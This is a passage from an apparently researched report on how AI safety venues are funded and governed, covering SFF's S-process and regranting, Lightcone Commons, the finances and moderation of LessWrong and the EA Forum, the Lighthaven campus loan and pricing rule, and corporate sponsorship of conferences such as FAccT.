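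The same list contains a possible example of recusal. SFF had six evaluators on its main track that year, and three each on tracks about freedom and fairness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, got $46,000 from the main track and $1,561,000 from the freedom track. Two of the main-track evaluators, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, are MIRI's president and chief executive, so they presumably stepped aside. But the evaluators may just have had different tastes, since there was a similar gap for PIBBSS, a research organisation that none of the publicly named main-track evaluators runs. It got $12,000 from the main track and $1,002,000 from the freedom track. Either way, an applicant can get a large grant if a few evaluators are enthusiastic, even when a majority vote might have given it nothing.

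The 2026 round strained this system. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that each evaluator nominally had 30 hours for over 200 applications, or nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator four times, still likes the process overall. Another evaluator was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), complaining of faulty software, five months between the deadline and the decisions, and colleagues whose curves didn't match their views. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and that colleague changed some of the curves after the critic objected. SFF's side replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals, and that the total number of proposals had risen from about 120 the year before.

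The curves also favour applicants who ask for more. If an evaluator draws a straight line that reaches zero at $200,000, then once the organisation has $100,000, the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. If the applicant persuades the evaluator that it could use $400,000, the next dollar after $100,000 is worth three quarters as much as the first, so the software gives the organisation more.

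An S-process panel is worse than a programme officer at keeping track of an organisation. The evaluators change, and they may not know that an applicant is about to run out of cash, or that Good Ventures would fund it anyway. Applicants also can't plan around the result. SFF expected the evaluators on its 2025 freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but they directed $14 million.

### Regranting and fast grants

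A regrantor is someone who receives a budget from a donor and chooses how to spend it. Applicants on Manifund can get an answer within days because they don't have to wait for a panel, and the whole exchange is public. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, started making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. It planned to expand them tenfold from $400,000.

Quick decisions by one person are good for small, unusual or urgent projects, but they give a regrantor's acquaintances an advantage over strangers. The grants are also usually too small to run a venue; an average Manifund grant, for example, would cover LessWrong's costs for about a week.

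SFF's speculators are also regrantors, but with more money. They approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, compared with about $6 million on Manifund in all of 2025. Most recipients get their money within a month of approval, long before the panel finishes.

Both SFF and Lightcone Commons refill a regrantor's budget when evaluators later support the same project. For example, if a regrantor on Lightcone Commons gives a project $10,000 and the project wins a grant in the next round, the first $10,000 goes back into the regrantor's budget. *Lightcone Commons* also encourages donors to give more to regrantors whose choices turn out well, and to reimburse part of the cost of near misses.

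A regrantor who funds friends with weak projects will therefore run out of money, but so will one who supports a good idea that evaluators take years to appreciate. Speculators and evaluators do disagree. Before the 2025 panel finished, speculators had awarded the Secure AI Project $520,000, and the evaluators then recommended only $383,000.

### Asking the users

A venue can also appeal to its users, who each decide whether it deserves their money. Lightcone's page on Manifund showed only $82,005 towards a goal of $1 million, but its later appeal on LessWrong did much better. That appeal was almost 15,000 words long and included a critic's advice not to donate. In response, one full-time alignment researcher gave Lightcone a whole year's donation budget for existential risk, and credited the forums with much of their own progress since 2021.

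Users know better than any evaluator whether a forum helps them, but they know less about its finances or what else their money could buy. Public fundraising works best for venues with many well-paid regulars. It works less well for a new conference, which has no regulars yet, or for a forum read mostly by students, which may be valuable but raise little.

SFF uses matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to add, say, 50 cents or $3 to each dollar that others give, up to a limit. Such pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28 percent, of SFF's 2025 recommendations. They push grantees to find other donors, which makes them less dependent on Tallinn. But SFF's algorithm raised the evaluations of applicants who accepted matching, to reflect the outside money it would attract. That overstates the benefit if the outside donors would have given anyway.

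### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opened the S-process to more donors in July 2026. Lightcone had already tried a faster version in 2023, which it announced in *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th*. That version had about five evaluators, and Tallinn was the main funder.

On the new platform, an evaluator's ranking also states how much each project should get before money moves on to the next. Donors who pick projects themselves rank them the same way, and other donors can rank evaluators instead. If two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has $10 million and would give the project up to $100,000, while the other has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. The first pays two thirds of the initial $100,000, or $66,667. The second pays the other third and the remaining $50,000, for a total of $83,333. This gives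 donors less reason to hold back and hope that somebody else pays. A donor could still pretend to care less about a popular project, but Mowshowitz thinks serious attempts to game the system would be obvious.

Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that others gave as much. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each. Two smaller gifts brought the provisional total to around $24 million.

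Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Lightcone aimed to announce recommendations by 23 October. By mid-November the donors had made their decisions, and Lightcone Commons had published a report on what the round funded. Further rounds are due every three months, though Habryka hopes to make them monthly in 2027. Applicants answer four required questions. Evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know. Donors can also advertise for work on a theme. The research organisation Ought sponsors a fund for epistemics, meaning how people form accurate beliefs, and applicants who use Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* also enter the general round. A discussion forum fits that theme much more easily than it fits a list of technical research areas.

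The faster process gives more influence to the people who sort the applications. Lightcone's staff give each application several ratings of one to five stars before it reaches the evaluators. The evaluators don't have to read everything, so a project with a low rating could go unfunded without anyone formally rejecting it. Evaluators also earn 2 percent of the money they direct, which pays them for their time but gives them a reason to seek donors as well as judge projects.

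The first evaluators included Yudkowsky, Habryka and Soares, who runs MIRI. The launch announcement doesn't mention recusal. Donors can discount an evaluator's advice if they know about such ties, but they may not know, because Lightcone allows evaluators to use pseudonyms. If most donors follow the same few evaluators, their donations will also reflect fewer independent judgments than there are donors.

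## Online forums: LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

Lightcone runs two of the three main forums for AI safety, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that also organises conferences and supports local groups, runs the third, the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum).

| | LessWrong | AI Alignment Forum | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
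| Launch | 2009, new version in 2017 | 2018 | 2014, new version in 2018 |
| Founder | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Oliver Habryka's team | Ryan Carey |
| Operator | Lightcone | Lightcone | CEA |
| Who may post | Anyone whose first submission passes moderation | Invited members | Anyone, subject to moderation |
| Main sources of money | Once mostly foundations, now mostly individuals | Same as LessWrong | Mostly Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving |

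Habryka's team was still part of the Center for Applied Rationality when it rebuilt LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure told donors on Manifund that the team took the name Lightcone in September 2021, and that Habryka later set up a separate nonprofit, which many of the staff joined. Its institutional funders have included Open Philanthropy, SFF and the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism community, gave it a grant in 2025. That December, Habryka wrote that Lightcone depended mostly on private individuals for funding.

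Lightcone's accounts don't list a separate cost for the Alignment Forum, which shares LessWrong's software and staff. Members' posts also appear on LessWrong, where other people can comment. Lightcone estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to get into the field using public material, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020 the best posts had cut this to 20 or 30 hours. Rohin Shah of DeepMind wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. Both assessments are impressions, but Shah's low final score makes the praise more believable.

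The EA Forum covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. CEA rebuilt it on LessWrong's open-source software, so LessWrong's donors have indirectly helped pay for the EA Forum too. CEA has also become more involved in grantmaking, and in late 2025 it was absorbing the EA Infrastructure Fund. Habryka doubted that the fund's new leaders would support Lightcone again, because he expected them to worry more about their reputation. CEA may therefore have a say in whether LessWrong's operator gets money.

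### What LessWrong costs

LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects outside the Lighthaven campus used about $1.7 million in donations in 2025. The campus needed another $400,000, and Lightcone also made a $1 million mortgage payment postponed from 2024, bringing the total to $3.1 million. With no overdue payment in 2026, Lightcone expected to need about $2 million.

Lightcone's staff earn roughly 70 percent of what Habryka thinks they could make in industry. They spent about eight staff months in 2025 reorganising the site's code, which made it faster and easier for AI coding tools to work with. Moderation also took much more time because new submissions more than tripled.

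The $1.7 million covers more than the forums. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, and received about $100,000 for it, less than its staff costs. It also built websites for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the US Democratic Party. Lightcone told donors that most of the money it needed would go to LessWrong and related projects, but did not give an exact split.

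### The 2026 fundraiser

When Lightcone appealed for money in December 2025, it had enough in the bank for less than a month. It hoped to raise $3 million and described what would happen at lower amounts:

| Amount raised | What Lightcone expected to do |
|---|---|
| Less than $1.4 million | Close, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere for LessWrong's content |
| About $1.4 million | Survive by mortgaging a property next to Lighthaven |
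| About $2 million | Continue as before, with one more major project and one or two more staff |

The mortgage would have cost about $70,000 a year in interest and another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income from the campus. Lightcone could also have stayed open below the $1.4 million threshold if it had firm promises of more money.

The first goal on the appeal's progress bar was $1 million, and at least one reader took that to be the amount Lightcone needed to survive. Lightcone replied that a $1.4 million goal would have made donors focus too much on a level that still meant major cuts. That worry is reasonable, but donors deciding whether a gift would keep the forum open needed to know the real threshold.

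SFF offered to add 12.5 cents to each dollar donated, up to $325,000. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, publicised the appeal in *Open Thread 413*. Alexander knows Lightcone's work well but isn't a neutral judge of it, because he helped write *AI 2027*.

By August 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, only $1,200 more than in June, and listed no fundraiser newer than the 2026 one. The page counts only gifts through one donation platform, and the previous year's appeal drew about 600 donors, so a good deal of money may have arrived by other routes. If SFF matched everything on the page, the total would be about $1.64 million. Lightcone therefore passed its survival threshold, and it had enough staff to launch Lightcone Commons in July, but the known gifts fall short of the $2 million it wanted.

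The 69 supporters gave an average of about $21,000 each. LessWrong used to rely on one dominant funder and now relies on a few dozen substantial donors. Losing the largest of them could still matter, since at least two donors in recent years have given $100,000, or 5 percent of the annual need.

### How a forum steers attention

Lightcone's staff decide which newcomers can post on LessWrong. Chatbots send the site hundreds or thousands of visitors a day, and many people submit text that a chatbot wrote, which often breaks the site's rules. Staff use software to detect AI-written text, and a new moderation screen has cut their processing time by about 40 percent. They could mistakenly reject a newcomer with a good idea who used a chatbot to improve their English. Lightcone shows rejected submissions on a public page, so outsiders can look for such mistakes.

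Readers vote on posts, and votes count for more when they come from users with more karma, the points earned from earlier votes. Suppose an established user's vote adds eight points and a newcomer's adds one. A post on interpretability that 15 established researchers vote for would get 120 points, while a post on an unfamiliar research agenda that 100 newcomers vote for would get 100. Weighting makes it harder for a crowd of new accounts to take over the site, but it also gives an advantage to agendas whose supporters arrived early. One critic of LessWrong wants to abolish weighted votes, arguing that they encourage groupthink.

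Habryka thinks voting works well enough for the site to handle many more good-faith posts. Hacker News, a technology forum, receives almost a hundred times as many submissions and ranks them with the same basic algorithm. This shows voting can handle the volume, but not that it picks out the best research.

Staff also choose which posts are eligible for the front page. When a reader asked why Lightcone's own launch announcement for *Lightcone Commons* was labelled a personal blog post, Lightcone answered that it mostly keeps organisational announcements off the front page. A newer feed shows each reader a personalised mix of posts and comments from the archives and recent discussion. Habryka, who reads the site for about two hours a day, thinks the feed shows too many old posts.

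The Alignment Forum is more selective, because only invited members can post there directly. This spares specialists from reading hundreds of beginners' posts, but a research agenda with few supporters among the members may get little attention there. Its other supporters can still post on LessWrong and hope that members notice.

Lightcone can also ban people, and Habryka announced several high-profile bans in 2025. Authors have some power to moderate the comments under their posts. This may encourage people who dread harsh replies to write, but it also lets an author remove a good objection. On the EA Forum, CEA sets the rules and appoints the moderators.

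Nobody has shown that a funder changed any of these rules or decisions, though a moderator's choice to keep a post off the front page would leave little trace.

Habryka wants to limit money from AI companies because of the risk of such influence. He would prefer that the companies and their current employees supply no more than about 40 percent of Lightcone's funding, or $800,000 of a $2 million budget. When a commenter argued that 20 independent-minded employees would be safer than one large foundation, Habryka agreed and said he regretted having relied so much on Open Philanthropy, but he doubted that colleagues would decide independently. He would not count DeepMind's safety staff towards the limit because he considers them more independent, so the limit depends partly on his opinion of the donors.

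Funders can also affect what people read without changing a forum's rules. If a foundation pays ten researchers to work on one agenda, they have more time to write posts, earn karma and vote on each other's work. Lightcone has similar influence through *Lightcone Commons*, where Habryka is one of the evaluators. A writer who hopes for a grant may hesitate to criticise him on LessWrong, even if he would never hold it against them.

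### The dispute over donating to Lightcone

The most common complaint is cost. One critic argued that a website of LessWrong's size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of the money. Another, commenting on an earlier appeal, calculated that six staff cost about $230,000 each and suggested halving their pay. Habryka answered that LessWrong is complex software with an unusual purpose, and that a forum with standard software and no serious moderation usually declines. The old site's collapse supports his point about moderation, but it doesn't show that the right budget is $1.7 million rather than, say, $800,000.

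Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy stated this doubt more precisely. Users write most of what makes a forum valuable, so much of that value might remain if the staff had less money. Rose guessed that the benefit of extra spending falls three to ten times more steeply at LessWrong than at many other grantees, but called the figure "very made-up". A donor who accepts this argument could still give to prevent closure, but would have much less reason to pay for new features.

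Donors also can't fund LessWrong separately from Lightcone's other projects. One person who had given $100,000 the year before gave nothing in the 2026 appeal, partly because they were unenthusiastic about Lightcone's influence campaigns and its work on *Deciding to Win*. This donor would have preferred one or two people to maintain LessWrong while the others did research or built something new. Another critic would gladly have paid for Lighthaven but not for LessWrong, which may merely draw writers away from their own blogs.

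Habryka replied that earmarking would change little. If Lightcone already planned to spend $1.2 million on LessWrong and received $500,000 for that purpose, it could use the gift and move $500,000 of other money elsewhere. Earmarked gifts would matter only if they exceeded what it already planned to spend. He takes donors' preferences into account, but he doesn't want to give up the freedom to start new projects. Splitting Lightcone into separate organisations would give donors a real choice, but it would take away that freedom.

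Mikhail Samin, a former donor, published a broader case against Lightcone on the EA Forum in November 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken at an event at Lighthaven, and Samin reported that Habryka was willing to rent the campus to AI companies even for recruiting people to make AI more capable. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this, because they had thought they were paying for a place that would help prevent an AI catastrophe.

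Lightcone calls its infrastructure "opinionatedly neutral" on the website of *Lightcone Commons*. Habryka says he won't exclude speakers because he disagrees with them, since that would pressure everyone around him to conform. But he charges more for events he considers harmful. DeepMind's alignment team might get a discount, Anthropic's might pay a little extra, and an OpenAI team working on capabilities would pay much more. Samin objected that in 2024 Habryka had mentioned only a fair price and "maybe somewhat more as a tax". Habryka says the policy has not changed. Lightcone could settle most of this dispute by publishing the policy, with examples of what it would charge, before it next asks for donations.

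Samin's other main charge concerns trust. He told Habryka about another organisation's plans, hoping the two would cooperate, and afterwards asked him not to use the information against that organisation. Habryka refused, saying that anyone who wants confidentiality should ask in advance and that he usually declines. Several readers found the story too vague to judge because Samin didn't say what the plans were or whose they were. A friend of Samin's also worried that Habryka could read private messages on LessWrong. Samin gave no example of this happening, but asked Lightcone for a safeguard that would be worth having under any operator, a promise to read established users' messages only for a reason such as suspected spam and only with other staff's knowledge.

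Readers had voted Samin's post down to −16 points at one count. In its own appeal, Lightcone quoted his advice not to donate, and potential donors were more likely to see it there.

Some people who like Lightcone think other charities are better. One donor illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one point for a given donation, and Lightcone makes each 20 percent better. A donation to Lightcone is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. If the best policy organisations are worth five points, the donor should choose them unless Lightcone improves everything by at least 50 percent. The calculation favours Lightcone for donors unless they are confident they know which kind of work is best.

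Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team behind *AI 2027*, gave Lightcone $10,000, partly because he trusted its honesty, despite doubts about LessWrong's overall effect. He said the site had given him feedback far faster than academic philosophy, where each paper took ten times as long to write and then years to publish. But he could imagine that politicians would take AI risk less seriously because they associated it with the forum's "nerdy weirdos" rather than with eminent professors. In that case, he thought, it might have been better if the site had never existed.

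Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, avoided most of these comparisons when he decided to give $3,000 to an earlier appeal. He tried to choose an amount that would fund LessWrong reasonably well if other users followed a similar policy. At $3,000 each, 667 people would cover Lightcone's $2 million.

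## Conferences, campuses and shared offices

Lightcone can charge for Lighthaven, its seven-building campus in Berkeley, in a way that it can't for LessWrong, because two conferences can't use the same rooms at the same time. Outside organisations run almost all of Lighthaven's events.

Habryka originally expected the campus to lose about $1 million a year. By late 2024 demand was so strong that *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, his appeal to donors, forecast that it would break even in 2025. It came fairly close:

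| $ million | 2024 | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Loan interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revenue | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Revenue was $600,000 higher than forecast, but running costs were $1 million higher than forecast. About $300,000 of those costs was property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption, and if it succeeds, a refund will cut the 2025 shortfall to about $100,000.

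MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, provided more than a third of the revenue. It booked the campus for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million. In December Habryka wrote that MATS was moving its summer programme to a space of its own. MATS paid less per day than almost any other customer, so Lightcone expected to gain from the change eventually, but it expected revenue to grow by only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026.

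### Who lent the money

Lightcone bought the site, a run-down hotel called the Rose Garden Inn, for $16.5 million in November 2022. By Lightcone's account in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, the money was a loan from Jaan Tallinn, and Lightcone owed him "~$16MM-or-a-hotel".

The county's property records name the lender as Slimrock Investments, a holding company in Singapore. *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, a question posted online, asked why Lightcone hadn't gone to a more ordinary lender, but got no replies. In May 2024, the bankrupt FTX sued Lightcone to recover money that FTX had given away. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the company that bought the hotel among the defendants. According to FTX's complaint, Slimrock lent $20 million for the purchase and renovation, and press coverage of the case identified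 Tallinn as Slimrock's owner. The complaint also alleged that FTX's foundation had paid a $1 million deposit on the hotel. Habryka denied that any FTX money went into the purchase, and Lightcone later settled the case.

A deed of trust and an assignment of rents secure the loan. If Lightcone stops paying, the lender can use the deed to force a sale of the property and the assignment to claim its income, which at Lighthaven is the fees organisers pay. A donor, by contrast, can only stop giving. But the lender can use these powers only if Lightcone breaks the terms, so while Lightcone keeps paying, the campus is better protected against a funder changing its mind than a forum that depends on annual grants.

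So far the loan seems to have been generous. The interest rate is 5 percent, or $1 million a year on $20 million, and Lightcone was able to postpone a year's payment when money was short. Commercial lenders offered it poor rates when it looked into borrowing against the property next door. If a bank had charged, say, 8 percent on the main loan, interest would have been $1.6 million and the 2025 shortfall would have been $1 million. The difference of $600,000 a year would be a subsidy from Tallinn, though it wouldn't appear in the accounts as a donation.

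The debt also means that closing the campus would do little to fund LessWrong. Habryka once guessed that a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel would pay about $15 million, and that $20 million was a fairer estimate of the property's value. The lender would be entitled to the full proceeds of a sale at either price.

Tallinn is both Lightcone's lender and the main donor behind SFF, so money moves between them in both directions. Lightcone paid $2 million in interest in 2025, including the postponed payment. SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone that year, of which Tallinn is holding back half. Lightcone therefore probably paid Tallinn's company more than it received from SFF. There is no public sign that Tallinn has used the loan to influence an event at Lighthaven, but Lightcone would have more to lose by offending him than by offending an ordinary donor.

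### A price halfway between two limits

Lightcone worked out a pricing rule for organisations it already knew. The organiser states *W*, the most it would pay before it preferred another venue. Lightcone estimates *C*, its marginal cost, which is the extra cost of hosting that event. The price is halfway between them:

*P* = (*C* + *W*) / 2.

If an event costs Lightcone $100,000 to host and the organiser would pay up to $200,000, the price is $150,000. Lightcone earns $50,000 above its costs, and the organiser pays $50,000 less than its limit. The organiser gets value worth 1.33 times what it pays.

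The most that event organisers would pay averaged about twice the marginal cost, so Lightcone multiplies its event revenue by 1.33 to estimate the value of its campus, Lighthaven. For 2025 it projected $3.1 million in event revenue, which implies a value of about $4.1 million, compared with costs of $3.6 million. Habryka concludes that Lighthaven is worth funding for anyone who already thinks its customers are worth funding.

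The multiplier is 2*W* / (*C* + *W*), where *C* is the marginal cost and *W* is the most organisers would pay. It is 1.2 if they would pay one and a half times the marginal cost and 1.5 if they would pay three times that cost. The campus's costs in 2025 were 1.125 times its revenue, so it was worth more to its users than it cost as long as the most they would pay averaged at least 1.29 times the marginal cost. That is well below the factor of two that Lightcone found.

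Organisers also have a reason to understate the most they would pay. One that would pay up to $200,000 but admits only to $160,000 gets the campus for $130,000 instead of $150,000. If many do this, Lighthaven is worth more than the formula suggests. Many organisers also told Lightcone after their events that the campus had been worth more than they had expected.

The rule leaves money for costs that don't depend on any single event. When the limit is twice the marginal cost, a third of the price is surplus. If every booking in 2025 had followed that pattern, the surplus would have been about $1.1 million, enough to pay the interest but not much else.

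One reader of the 2024 appeal thought Lightcone was being too nice and suggested charging regular customers close to the most they would pay, because they would lose the whole benefit if the campus closed. In 2025, a smaller increase would have covered the shortfall if no customers had left. The price in the example would have risen from $150,000 to about $169,000, with all other prices rising in proportion, and the organiser would still have come out $31,000 ahead.

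### Rent paid out of grants

Donations to Lightcone covered only 11 percent of Lighthaven's costs in 2025, but many of the venue's customers are nonprofits that pay with grants. MATS, for example, gets most of its funding from grants and doesn't charge the researchers it trains. If the $1.2 million it paid Lighthaven also counts as philanthropy, donors covered 44 percent of the costs. If grants also paid for half of the other bookings, which is only a guess, their share rises to 72 percent.

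Under the pricing rule, some of the extra money a funder gives an event goes to Lighthaven. If a foundation gives a conference an extra $40,000 for its venue and the organiser truthfully raises its limit by that amount, the rent rises by $20,000, even though the event costs no more to host.

A funder that won't support Lighthaven directly can still help pay for it through its grantees. Good Ventures stopped paying for grants to Lightcone, but according to Habryka, many Open Philanthropy grantees said Lightcone's work helped them substantially. If some of them used their grants to rent rooms at Lighthaven, Good Ventures was still helping to pay for the campus.

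Rent from event organisers is better evidence of a venue's quality than a direct grant to the venue, because the organisers could have spent the money on another venue or on salaries. By late 2024, every annual conference that had used Lighthaven wanted to come back. But they might not be able to pay if Coefficient Giving cut its grants to training programmes and conferences.

Customers from outside AI safety reduce this risk. Lightcone made money on Manifest, a conference about prediction markets, even after counting staff time. It also runs its own annual conference for bloggers, LessOnline, which barely broke even in its first year but made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025, when it drew over 600 people. So people will pay the full cost of some meetings in this community, at least when the organiser also runs the building.

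### Other conferences and offices

Unlike LessOnline, Effective Altruism Global sells tickets below cost. CEA, which runs both the conferences and the EA Forum, relies on donors, above all Coefficient Giving, to cover the difference. Habryka guessed that these conferences and their regional versions cost around $6 million a year between 2020 and early 2023. The subsidy lets students and people between jobs attend. But CEA loses money on each extra guest, so it has a financial reason to be selective, in addition to wanting a useful mix of people.

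FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, also runs a shared office in Berkeley and a series of Alignment Workshops, which it planned to expand from two a year to three, with new locations in Asia and the Global South. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for the commitments FAR.AI received in 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the AI Safety Fund. Most of the growth it describes is in research, including an expansion of the technical team from 15 to more than 30, so the workshops probably get a small part of the money.

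FAR.AI presents its range of funders as a source of resilience and independence, but the five overlap. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, received around $100 million from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn finances SFF, and both he and Schmidt Sciences contributed to the AI Safety Fund. Three sets of donors therefore appear on the list twice. FAR.AI is still safer than a venue with one patron, because the intermediaries make their own decisions, but one donor's financial losses could affect two of FAR.AI's funders at once.

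Money from AI companies also comes through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up in 2023 with philanthropic partners. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. FAR.AI was one of 11 grantees that shared just over $5 million. An average share would be less than 2 percent of FAR.AI's $30 million, and the grant was for a specific study of language models. A researcher at a FAR.AI workshop therefore has little reason to worry about this money, though the fund is less independent of the companies than it was under Meridian.

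The International Dialogues on AI Safety are much smaller meetings that bring together senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere to discuss how to limit the risks. *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, a page in the Packard Foundation's grants database, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The foundation's money comes from the computer company Hewlett-Packard, so the dialogues have at least one large donor outside the small group that pays for most of the field. But each grant lasts only 12 months and the second was half the size of the first, which makes it hard to plan meetings that depend on trust built over years.

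The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, is closer to a scientific society. Researchers can join it, and its conference includes invited talks and papers chosen from open submissions, so people who have never met the organisers can get onto the programme.

Shared offices are harder to fund than conferences because they need money every month. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) each house researchers from several organisations, who can talk over lunch instead of waiting for the next workshop. At an office like Lightcone's old one, a cost of $1.4 million a year split among 100 regular users would come to $14,000 each. An established organisation can include that in a grant application, but a newcomer without a grant usually can't.

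The operator of a shared office can give some newcomers free desks, but then it has to decide who deserves one. If it instead gives desks to whoever can pay, people whose research agendas already have funding will fill the office. In both cases a funder's earlier choices affect who meets whom, even if the funder never sees the list of members.

### Who chooses the speakers and guests

A meeting's organisers usually choose its speakers, and its funders rarely do. How much freedom the organisers have depends on whether they invite people or select papers.

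| Meeting | Main sources of money | Who chooses the speakers | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events that rent Lighthaven | Tickets, grants and sponsors | The organiser | Depends on the organiser |
| Effective Altruism Global | CEA's donors and tickets | CEA | Applicants whom CEA accepts |
| FAR.AI's workshops | FAR.AI's donors | FAR.AI | Mainly invited researchers |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Foundations | The organisers and senior scientists | Invited scientists |
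| Large academic conferences | Registration fees and sponsors | Peer reviewers, and organisers for invited talks | Mostly anyone who registers |

At an academic conference, hundreds of reviewers decide which papers to accept. One example is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which covers the social effects of computer systems. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full papers, 21 percent more than the year before. To keep out a particular line of criticism, a sponsor would have to influence reviewers it doesn't know, across many papers.

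At a small invitation-only meeting, the person who raises the money may also write the guest list. That person can easily leave out a critic, who may never find out. There are still good reasons to hold such meetings. Chinese and American scientists will probably speak more freely in private than in front of a thousand people, and a workshop for specialists gets less done if half the guests need the basics explained.

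Funders often attend conferences themselves. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a gathering of a few hundred people in Berkeley that October, where funders and AI company executives mixed with safety activists, politicians and journalists. The Golden Gate Institute for AI organises it every year. A young researcher there might meet somebody who could pay for the next two years of their work, which is more useful to an unknown person than an online application form. But it could also make the researcher more careful about criticising an agenda the funder favours.

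A venue's owner has less control over an event than its organiser but shares the blame for it. In 2024 critics objected to several speakers at Manifest, a conference held at Lighthaven, because of their views on race. The organisers had invited the speakers, and anyone could buy a ticket. Habryka said that renting out Lighthaven didn't mean endorsing the people who came. A donor worried about its reputation may not accept that distinction, so Lightcone could lose support because of guests it didn't choose. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants that could harm Moskovitz's reputation.

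### What companies buy at academic conferences

AI companies sponsor large academic conferences mainly to find people to hire. NeurIPS, one of the biggest AI research conferences, described itself to exhibitors in 2024 as "an extraordinary recruiting opportunity", while asking them to respect its scientific mission. It sold five levels of exhibitor package. Companies at the top two, Diamond and Platinum, could apply to speak at its Expo, a programme of industry talks and demonstrations separate from the peer-reviewed papers.

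Two smaller machine learning conferences publish their prices for 2026:

| | MLSys | AISTATS |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond package | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Platinum package | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Free registrations with Diamond | 12 | 8 |
| CVs of attendees who agree to share them | Yes | Yes |
| Public thanks for Diamond sponsors | Opening reception | Opening plenary |

These packages are cheap for an AI company. Senior technical staff at OpenAI earn about $900,000 a year in cash and shares, so a Diamond package at MLSys costs about ten days of one person's pay, and one at AISTATS costs about six. A company that finds one good employee through the CV database has probably got its money's worth, and has no need to ask for anything else.

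Some sponsorship packages include paper awards. MLSys offers Diamond exhibitors the chance to sponsor its best student paper award, and ACL (2026), which runs the main conferences on computer processing of human language, sells sponsorship of best paper awards at the same level. Sponsoring an award does not mean choosing the winner, but it puts the company's name beside work that independent judges admired, and a student who wins may think better of the company.

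FAccT has had to deal with these questions more openly than most conferences, because many of its papers criticise the companies that might sponsor it. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google had wanted Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. FAccT had accepted the disputed paper for its March 2021 meeting, and Google was one of the sponsors.

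The organisers suspended Google's sponsorship. One of them, Michael Ekstrand, said the executive committee thought this was in the community's best interests and would reconsider its policy before the next conference (*Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*, Times Higher Education). He did not say whether Google could sponsor the conference again.

In a statement covered by Inside Higher Ed, some researchers asked other conferences to go further by refusing sponsorship from organisations such as Google and refusing to review papers that company lawyers had edited. The second demand addresses the influence a company can have through employees who write papers, even at conferences it does not sponsor.

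FAccT continued to take corporate money. Its 2021 *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* argued that outside contributions keep the conference affordable for people from different countries and professions. This is a strong argument for a conference about fairness, because higher fees would first exclude community groups and researchers from poorer countries. For 2022, FAccT's *Sponsorship Benefits* promised all sponsors the same standardised report on the conference, which saves organisers time and gives large sponsors less opportunity to ask for something special.

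FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, which Barocas and Hildebrandt reviewed in 2023, still welcomes companies as well as foundations, but acknowledges that their money raises two concerns. One is the conference's independence, which organisers can protect by keeping sponsors out of the selection of papers and speakers. The other is the legitimacy a sponsor gains from its association with the conference. Critics of corporate involvement in AI ethics have compared it to tobacco companies' support for health research. A company could gain legitimacy from sponsorship even if it never tried to influence a paper, and the only sure way for organisers to prevent that is to turn the sponsor down.

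## How scientific societies paid for meetings and journals

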